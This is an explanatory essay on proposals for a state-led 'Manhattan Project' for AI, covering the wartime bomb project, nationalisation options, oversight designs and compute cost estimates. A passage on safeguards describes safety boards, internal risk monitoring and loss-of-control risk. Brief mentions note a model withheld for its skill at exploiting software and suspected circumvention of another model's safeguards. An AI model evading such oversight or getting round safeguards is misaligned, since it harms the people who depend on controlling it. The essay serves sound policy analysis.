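# Manhattan Projects for military AI, and whether military and commercial AI need separate oversight

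## What would a Manhattan Project for AI mean?

A "Manhattan Project for AI" is a plan, and sometimes just a slogan, for a government to drive the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as the United States drove the building of the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The phrase spread after November 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended such a programme. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, where it is more common than some fifty others, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. People mean different things by the phrase, and the differences are easier to see by comparison with the original project.

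### The wartime project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that Germany seemed to be working on them. Physicists had learned only months earlier that when a neutron (a particle without electric charge) hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about one in 140 uranium atoms and can't be separated from the rest by chemistry. Most of the later spending went to factories that separated it by other means or made plutonium, a man-made alternative.

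For two years the work stayed small and scientists ran it. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010), dates the change to 1942, when the Army Corps of Engineers took over. An order of 13 August created the Manhattan Engineer District, with its first office in New York. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the project, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale construction. From then on the scientists supported a construction effort under military command, though they still designed the weapon. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, from the spring of 1943.

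Private companies did much of the rest. Groves appealed to the patriotism of the chemical firm DuPont, hired Tennessee Eastman to operate one of the uranium plants, and ordered equipment from Westinghouse and General Electric. The government led the project by choosing the goal, paying for everything and taking the whole output, but this left plenty of room for industry.

The project was also rushed. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, so in May 1942 the scientific leaders recommended pursuing all four candidates at once. In November a policy committee dropped one of them on the advice of Groves and the chemist James Conant, and moved the other three towards full-scale production, largely without the pilot plants that a manufacturer would normally build first. Breakdowns followed, and in December 1943 Groves had to shut down the first unit of the electromagnetic plant because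 rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted out its magnets. The Allies were hurrying because they feared a German bomb, and they learned only in 1944 that this fear was misplaced. Germany was little nearer a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning.

At its peak the project employed 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had cost about $2.2 billion, according to Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, a shorter official account. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), puts the original estimate at roughly $148 million and converts the final bill to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The think tank Brookings, in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, arrives at $20 billion in 1996 dollars for a slightly shorter period, which is noticeably more, given the inflation between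 those two dates. (It was still cheap by the standards of the war, which cost the United States about $3.3 trillion in the same 1996 dollars.)

The Manhattan Project's share of the economy is a steadier measure of its size. In its most expensive year, the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 0.4% of US GDP was about $122 billion in 2025.

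Very few people could have objected to the spending, because very few knew about it. Many of the workers learned what they had been making only when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders, who were themselves uninformed, gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check. Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise because Groves could make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics as long as the White House backed him. People who worry about oversight may view that secrecy less favorably.

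The Manhattan Project needed priority as well as money, because war factories were competing for the same steel, copper and machine tools. Under the American system of priority ratings, suppliers filled higher-rated orders first. According to *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's own history, the project's overall rating stayed level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention, and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But the project could assign AAA, a higher rating, to particular orders when it could justify doing so. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Conant counted the AAA rating among the turning points of the whole effort. When the Army could not find enough copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils. The US government still has a comparable power under the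 Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders at the front of the queue. Berg and Ho suggest that an AI project could use the act to get power plants running sooner.

All this effort went into one product, a fission bomb. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that it should help to win the war sooner and that each bomb would equal between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, released the energy of about 21,000 tons. According to *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019), everyone on the project knew after that test that they had succeeded. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August.

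### The vocabulary of AI

An AI project would produce an AI model, a trained program that turns inputs such as text or images into outputs. Training sets the program's weights, a very long list of numbers that store what it has learned. The developer's computers give the program an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and it predicts what comes next. They then measure the error and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After an enormous number of repetitions the predictions become good, and further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who obtains it and has enough computers can run the model.

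Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Specialists measure a training run's compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). Training Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most that Berg and Ho knew of in July 2025. Models like these, among the most capable of their time, are called frontier models.

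Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than any person at such work. *'AI is like fake news'* (Business Today, 2026) describes the field's use of the two terms in much the same way. There is no agreed test for either, so a government that set out to build AGI would first have to decide what counts as AGI.

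On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, which the Hindustan Times reproduces in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope that the old one had in US law. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, including spam filters. "Super Intelligence" in a recent federal document therefore means AI in general and does not imply a machine more intelligent than every human. The order does not change earlier documents, and it told the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days.

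A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear fission is the classic case, since it is used in both power stations and bombs. An AI model that finds flaws in software is also dual-use, because a company can use it to repair its own systems and a military unit can use it to break into someone else's.

### Three things that share the name

Martin and Halina already found calls for a Manhattan Project in AI "thick on the ground" in 2019. People applied the label to military research and to the attempt to build AGI at DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London. Ron Brachman, who had directed work on cognitive systems at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to give a machine the competence of a three-year-old. People now use the phrase for a state race to AGI, a large defence programme or a government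 science platform.

A state race to AGI is a programme in which a government directs and pays for frontier AI development to reach AGI before a rival does. The congressional commission meant this in 2024 when it spoke of "racing to and acquiring" the technology. Berg and Ho summarise the idea as a project that the US government starts, that pools private companies' compute, and that spends a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme.

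Berg and Ho also estimate how much computing such a project could buy. They assume that it spends $244 billion a year for three years. By their figures, that is the same share of GDP as the American space agency received at the height of Apollo, and twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. They also assume that a fifth of the money goes to costs other than hardware, and that computing per dollar rises 30% a year. If all the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles their output, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A separate estimate, based on the chipmaker Nvidia's projected American sales, is 3 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

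Besides money, such a project could draw on the chips that companies now divide among themselves. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling these chips would by itself multiply the compute behind the largest project four or five times and bring progress in scale forward by about a year. They assume ample political support, and acknowledge that more money can't eliminate the time needed for experiments before a very large training run. They also leave open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on private firms. Those are large gaps, because secrecy and command are much of what distinguished the wartime project from an ordinary large construction project.

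A large defence programme, by contrast, buys AI and adapts it to military work without trying to build the most capable model. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov used the phrase in something like this sense in September 2026, when he told a technology conference in Lviv that his country needed a "new Manhattan Project". Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, reports that he meant an army of humanoid and ground robots to take over the infantry's most dangerous jobs. The comparison rests on urgency, as he wanted the first humanoid-like machines at the front within six months and an assault without infantry within a year. The Pentagon's Project Meridian, the subject of Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, is military planning of this type without the Manhattan Project name. It gives Elon Musk, the weapons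 entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich 120 days to map future warfare.

A government science platform gives researchers shared computers, data and AI models for making discoveries. The American one is the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) places it under the Energy Department and describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials, too, use "Manhattan Project" to mean different things. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the whole AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, nine months before that order.

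The Congressional Research Service compared the bomb project with later programmes on funding, the sense of threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the result, and the same criteria help here. A race to AGI has a rival and a single goal, at least on paper, but its product would have customers far beyond the government. In a defence programme, the state is the customer and wants many products at once. The Genesis order calls for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges, so it looks more like the American energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, which had several goals that sometimes conflicted, than like the bomb project. Evidence for or against one of these undertakings may have little bearing on the others.

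### Who builds and who oversees

Arguments about a Manhattan Project for AI tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether the state should lead the development of AI. The second is who should oversee the AI that armed forces use, and in particular whether military and commercial AI need separate rules and supervisors ("two-track oversight"). During the Second World War, the Army both built the bomb and controlled it, so the distinction hardly arose. It did in 1946, when, as Fehner and Gosling relate, Congress kept atomic research a government monopoly but transferred it from the Army to a civilian commission.

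Two members of a parliamentary defence committee might disagree about both who should develop AI and who should oversee its military use. One might want a state-led project because she trusts only a government site to keep the model's weights from foreign spies. She would see no need for a separate military overseer, since the same model would draft tax letters and sort satellite pictures, and one regulator could examine it for both. Her colleague might prefer to leave development to companies, which he thinks are faster. But he would want a separate inspectorate for military AI, with staff cleared to inspect the secret government computer networks that an ordinary regulator cannot enter.

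## Who has proposed a state-led AI project, and in what form?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the fullest early account of a state-led AI project in "The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 online essay series *Situational Awareness*. A congressional commission, an Army general and a left-wing journalist have since made their own proposals, which have little in common.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

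Aschenbrenner writes mainly as a forecaster. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people support it. He sees its timing, its allies and how competently it is run as the open questions. In his forecast, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and train AGI on a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Perhaps a hundred million copies of it would then do AI research, leading to superintelligence by about 2030.

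The existing labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), probably through a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. He compares the result to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect researchers to become military employees, but says they might. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could sell the technology for civilian use, much as Boeing drew on its experience building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

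The weights and the methods behind them would be secret, and researchers would have to accept vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Congress would know about the project because it would be voting on trillions of dollars in funding. Aschenbrenner points out that even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, and he would like the Senate to confirm the new project's key officials.

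He expects the government to step in for several reasons. He thinks superintelligence could make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that officials would not leave it in a chief executive's hands, just as they would not leave nuclear weapons there. He does not believe a private company can protect its model weights from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and he considers this reason almost sufficient by itself. He also expects competition to push labs past safety problems faster than ordinary regulation could respond. Finally, he thinks only a government could assemble a coalition of democracies and stop hostile states from building their own superintelligence.

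Aschenbrenner bases his timeline on an analogy with Covid-19. In February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected a similarly sudden shift once AI did something frightening, such as hacking critical systems unaided, or once officials discovered Chinese spies inside the labs. He predicted that by around 2026 or 2027 people in Washington would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and that work would begin between late 2026 and 2028.

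These reasons support close government control better than they support a merger. The Pentagon decides what weapons Boeing and Lockheed Martin build for it, though they remain separate companies. The argument for one project depends on the further claims that the labs must pool their chips and researchers to stay ahead of China, and that competing labs won't slow down for safety.

### The commission's plan and the Army's

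In July 2024, some of Donald Trump's allies were drafting an executive order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch Manhattan Projects for Defense* (2024). The draft also included a review of "burdensome" regulations and "industry-led" agencies that would evaluate AI models and secure them against foreign adversaries. Companies would therefore have gained both military contracts and a large say in their own supervision.

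The proposal that made the phrase famous came that November in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. The first of its 32 recommendations is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commissioners define AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but add that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a description closer to superintelligence.

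The commission asked Congress for two things. The first was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, with the money to back them. Congress normally votes funds a year at a time, which makes it hard for companies to count on government business when deciding whether to build a data centre. The second was a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of the two ratings in today's Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and roughly the counterpart of the wartime AAA. But the Manhattan Project used AAA only for particular orders, while the commission's wording could cover almost anything that AI companies buy. If two labs held DX orders for the same chips, the rating wouldn't determine which order came first.

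The commissioners didn't say who would run the programme or what would be secret. Since the money would go to existing companies, the labs would presumably stay private and become contractors. The recommendation also contains no safety rules, which fit the politics in Washington at the time. According to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), both parties were keen to outcompete China, and neither the administration nor Congress planned to regulate AI much.

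*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* is a paper by Major General Jake Kwon, a director of strategic operations at Army headquarters, and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that published it. They propose that the Army play a supporting role similar to the one it had in the original Manhattan Project. They don't want to confine AI researchers to a closed site, because they think modern AI depends on refining known methods across a large network of firms. The labs would stay private, and the Army would support them from outside.

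Kwon and Jensen propose faster contracting and short deployments of Army Reserve and National Guard units to help build data centres and power plants. The Army would also train soldiers in the welding and wiring these sites need. New teams of counterintelligence agents, signals intelligence analysts and cyber specialists would help companies understand how foreign spies get in. Kwon and Jensen also want these teams to manage what adversaries believe about American progress, to avoid speeding up an arms race, and to respect Americans' legal protections against military and intelligence surveillance. They don't explain how a team would reconcile these duties inside a private company whose staff are mostly civilians. Their plan would provide much of what Groves's engineers and guards provided, but it gives no one his authority to tell the laboratories what to build.

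### From security rules to seizure

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, provide terms for these differences. Total nationalisation means the state takes full ownership and control. Under "soft nationalisation", companies stay in private hands while the state gradually increases its influence over them. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from light to heavy, and expect the government to use as many as its security concerns seem to require.

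In the lightest form of state involvement, the government only requires companies to disclose information. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and disclose the results of certain safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can easily impose security rules, such as background checks on staff or guarded storage for weights, on a company that wants secret government work, because they can write the rules into the contract. Imposing them on other companies would probably take a new law.

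The government can use priority contracts without a new law while the Defense Production Act is in force, though Congress has to renew the act from time to time. Title I of the act, which authorises these contracts, was in effect when GAO (2025), the congressional audit office, testified on the act. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the act also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. A president who directed enough chips to a government project could make frontier training impossible elsewhere without nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without Congress or the courts. In early 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might invoke the act against the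 company.

Partnerships, in the middle of the range, depend mostly on money and consent. The government can fund joint research, buy shares (as it has in the chipmaker Intel) or negotiate a seat on the board. Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture is among the partnerships with the most government involvement. Merging competing labs would also raise antitrust questions. A general licensing system, which would require companies to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model, would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

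A full takeover faces the highest legal barrier. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but the title granting it lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical*. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. Cheng and Katzke doubt that a full takeover would happen. Several of the AI labs' parent companies were already worth more than $1 trillion each in 2024, the labs are hard to separate from the rest of those companies' business, and policymakers tend to credit private competition for the American lead in AI.

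The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Beijing already shapes its AI companies through model registration, data rules, state procurement and the allocation of computing power. Beijing could seize a lab more easily than Washington could, but it has less need to, and a seizure might drive away the engineers who make the lab valuable.

### The forecast in late 2026

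Aschenbrenner's forecast can't have failed yet, because the period in which he expected the project to start has only just begun. Parts of it have held up well. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is close to the frightening demonstration he had in mind. The Cairo Review adds that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was reportedly using Mythos by early June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government later intervened to temporarily restrict access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization".

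The United States has not merged its AI labs or moved the leading researchers to a secure site. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models before release, and rejected compulsory licensing. The Pentagon's Project Meridian is only a study (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). In mid-2026, the Cairo Review concluded that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization" and that the labs were becoming something like regulated strategic infrastructure under private owners.

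So far this looks more like the course Cheng and Katzke predicted. However, they somewhat overstate their disagreement with Aschenbrenner by presenting his forecast as total nationalisation, when he expected something closer to defence contracting. The two forecasts differ on whether the labs become one project. If the labs are still competing at the end of 2028, Aschenbrenner will have been wrong about that, however closely officials supervise them by then. He could still claim success, though, because his phrase "in some form" is so loose.

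### Nationalisation for other reasons

Some people want the state to take over AI companies for reasons other than winning a race. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) on 30 October. Many readers took it for a bailout plan, so on 2 November he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but his main complaint is that a few very rich men control a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives. He therefore sees ownership as a question of sovereignty, which he thinks the public has to win.

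Ackerman would bring existing AI companies under government control rather than build a new model or a secret laboratory. He had described a legal route about a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. When the AI bubble burst and the companies came asking for help, the government would use the Defense Production Act to set contract terms just short of confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. He argues that AI is too important to leave with its owners if it is as vital to national security as they claim.

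He conceded in that essay that the act might not allow outright nationalisation, that his idea had little political support, and that he had no full programme. He suggested restoring the lapsed requisition power, which would remove one obstacle, but the government would still have a constitutional duty to pay for seized property. His plan would also give the Pentagon operational control of data centres, which is odd given his objection to the industry's ties with the security state.

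Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a more conditional case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that both companies began with promises to serve humanity and then gave way to the market incentives they had warned about. Adam Thierer rejects all such proposals. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control, always with the same argument.

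### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but she proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous. First, Congress would by law give binding powers to a board of civilians with expertise in AI risk. The technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe, before training a large model, after the first stage of training, and before using the model internally or giving it new access. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from above.

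Two other groups would monitor the project from inside. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not help decide how to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this separation because those decisions involve value judgements and pressure from rivals, either of which can distort an estimate. Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. She suggests a special inspector general, like the one who oversaw the reconstruction of Afghanistan, because ordinary government auditors are unlikely to know enough about AI.

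Another office, separate from the builders, would track China's progress and prepare for crises. She wants written plans for what to do if the United States pauses development, a nuclear-armed rival threatens war, China gains the lead, someone steals the model weights, or people within the project attempt a coup.

The Manhattan Project had no board with binding authority. The closest equivalent was the Interim Committee, which was created only in 1945 and could only advise the president. Four physicists advised the committee but weren't full members. Scientists who opposed using the bomb on Japan had to rely on a report and a petition, which no one was obliged to act on. The project's own physicists, rather than a separate body, assessed whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Intelligence about rivals was poor, and several of the scientists later believed that mistaken estimates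 of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been.

These safeguards would probably slow an AGI project greatly. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so a board that kept to its rules might have to stop work until the science improved. She thinks the project should accept such a pause, but it is hard to see how a programme for "racing to" AGI could do so.

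A more basic objection is that a single project concentrates power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with lightly regulated private development. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. The paper rates the national project as less prone to misuse by outsiders (low risk, versus high under private development) but more likely to lead to war or permanent authoritarian rule (high risk of each, versus medium). It rates the risk of losing control of the AI itself as high in both cases.

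Supporters of a single project usually reply that it gives overseers fewer organizations to watch. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could also have a single set of thresholds for pausing, so no company could gain an advantage by choosing weaker ones. She adds that a few companies already hold a great deal of power. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, elections and military law have restrained the American government for centuries, while the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test.

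The reply is convincing about competition between companies and the cost of inspection, but less so about abuse by the government itself, which Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves outside her design. Her board would judge technical safety but have no say over what the president did with a model that passed. Inspectors of a single secret project would also have only the project's own account to go on, whereas inspectors who suspect one of several private labs can compare it with the others.

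## Is AI enough like the atomic bomb for the model to work?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear field for lessons about AI, shows how nuclear precedents can inform policy even where the technologies differ. But building AI the way the United States built the bomb would work only if AI shared the features that let a government buy a result quickly and keep it.

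### A goal with no finish line

By 1942 physicists had already done most of the hard science behind the bomb. They knew that enough uranium-235, packed closely enough, would explode, so the remaining problems were how to make the material and how to pack it. Martin and Halina argue that AI had no such scientific basis in 2019, because nobody understood the principles behind intelligence in machines or animals, and they considered a crash programme in AI a much riskier investment. A narrower project, such as a missile guidance program, can have a clear test of success, but dividing the work this way produces many separate projects instead of a single large one.

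The best defence of the comparison is that this difference may be temporary. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts. Ten years later, separate teams could work on enrichment, metallurgy and explosives at the same time, and more money made the work go faster. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway" and suggest signs that would show AI had reached it: researchers would know roughly how results improve with computing power and data, experiments would give quick feedback, and labs would suddenly seek and attract far more money.

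In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI probably wasn't ready for a Manhattan Project, partly because no lab had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and treats growth in compute as the key physical trend behind frontier progress. Engineers therefore have a method that keeps working, even without a full theory of why it does, and the scientific objection is much weaker than it was in 2019. But without an agreed test for AGI, the director of a state project still couldn't tell when the work was done.

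Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas AI's strategic value rises by degrees, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon". They expect a general-purpose technology that will most benefit the country that applies it most widely. Supporters of a race can answer that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lead that rivals could never close, which would make AGI a threshold like acquiring the bomb. The strategic half of the comparison depends on that forecast.

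Chessen, a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, would rather copy the Apollo programme, because it was public, civilian and useful well beyond its original purpose. But Apollo's goal was as definite as building the bomb. Their plan has seven goals, including wider AI education, more power generation and diplomacy with China, so it would resemble Apollo more in its openness than in its structure.

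### Private owners with wartime budgets

The critics have a stronger case on ownership. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector, and concludes that governments can no longer hope to monopolise the technology. A commentary in the South China Morning Post describes the American state as having gone from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant".

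In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) calls the Manhattan Project a model of state industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms as research spending was moving from government to business. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and now rely increasingly on Wall Street, so the people in charge have large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for regulation, Tooze writes, others immediately suspected them of protecting their market position.

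States have absorbed one powerful technology after another, including tanks, missiles and supercomputers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects them to do the same with frontier AI, though he fears how much power that could concentrate. He may well be right that states will move in that direction, but they had a hold over the makers of tanks and missiles because they were almost the only customers. AI companies have many other customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, market demand was growing fastest for coding and for AI that carries out tasks by itself.

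Money used to be the clearest example of something only a state could provide. In 2019, Martin and Halina put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. They thought AI might attract that much worldwide over several decades, but not in a single project. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists what four companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. Berg and Ho convert the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy to 2025 dollars, and each of the four companies plans to spend more than that amount.

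| Annual spending | Billions of dollars | Multiple of the Manhattan Project's share |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP (0.4%) | 122 | 1 |
| NASA's share at the height of Apollo (0.8%) | 244 | 2 |
| Amazon, 2026 | 220 | 1.8 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2026 | up to 205 | 1.7 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about 170 | 1.4 |
| Meta, 2026 | up to 145 | 1.2 |
| The four companies together | up to 740 | 6.1 |
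| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | 50 | 0.4 |

The company totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and many of the AI chips will run models for customers instead of training new ones. OpenAI's $50 billion is a better guide to a single AGI effort's budget, and it is less than half the wartime share. A government spending at the Manhattan Project's rate could therefore outspend OpenAI, but not the whole industry.

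A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would no longer dwarf private efforts. Levin and Maas had in mind a programme with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, effectively beyond private means. At 10 to 100 times OpenAI's compute budget, such a programme would now cost $500 billion to $5 trillion a year, compared with the roughly $1 trillion a year that the United States spends on defence.

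### What the money would buy

Berg and Ho get their estimate for three years of Apollo-scale spending from one line of arithmetic:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar) × (100 × 24 × 3,600 seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

If hardware takes 80% of the budget and chips improve by 30% a year, the programme's hardware would be worth about $779 billion at 2025 prices. Based on what a dollar bought in 2025 with Nvidia's H100 chip doing 16-bit arithmetic, that hardware could in theory perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second, or 1.5 × 10²⁹ over 100 days. Assuming the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed and 8-bit arithmetic doubles their output, the total falls to 1.2 × 10²⁹.

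Compute is proportional to the budget, so spending at the Manhattan Project's rate would buy half as much, about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. (Berg and Ho use all of NASA's share of GDP, while Levin and Maas put the peak for Apollo alone at only 0.4%.) Three years at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion, slightly less than the upper end of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

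The second estimate is based on Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho project that American buyers will spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, and arrive at 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. In their text, they convert this to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit, so the same 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation gives about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is safer to use because it agrees with this calculation.

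These projections now look low. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled during that year. If it only doubled in each of the next two years, it would reach 80 million by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho's 27 million would then be a third of the world total, about the same share that Google and Meta together owned at the end of 2025. Nvidia's revenue also suggests that the projections are low. It reached $115.8 billion in a single quarter, according to *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*, an article on a German investors' website, although this includes sales outside the United States.

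### Chips and electricity

Uranium-235 and plutonium were the scarce inputs to the bomb, and chips and electricity are the nearest equivalents for AI. *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, Minval Politika's Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that governments can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI. That is clearly true of model weights and methods, which are only information, but less true of chips. Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's stock of chips from the electrical capacity of its data centres, although it is much less certain about Google's and Meta's frontier labs.

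Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Running a copy still takes chips, but far fewer than training the model did. A government that controlled the supply of chips could therefore limit who trains a frontier model much more effectively than who uses one.

Newer figures support Berg and Ho's estimate that pooling the companies' chips would give the largest project four or five times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of those operating worldwide. Adding its rough figures for Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta brings the total to between six and seven million, about four times OpenAI's.

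To get more chips, the state would have to take them from other work. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 roughly half of Meta's AI compute went to choosing posts and advertisements. A government might be willing to divert chips from advertising for 100 days. Interrupting cloud services would be harder, since many other businesses depend on them.

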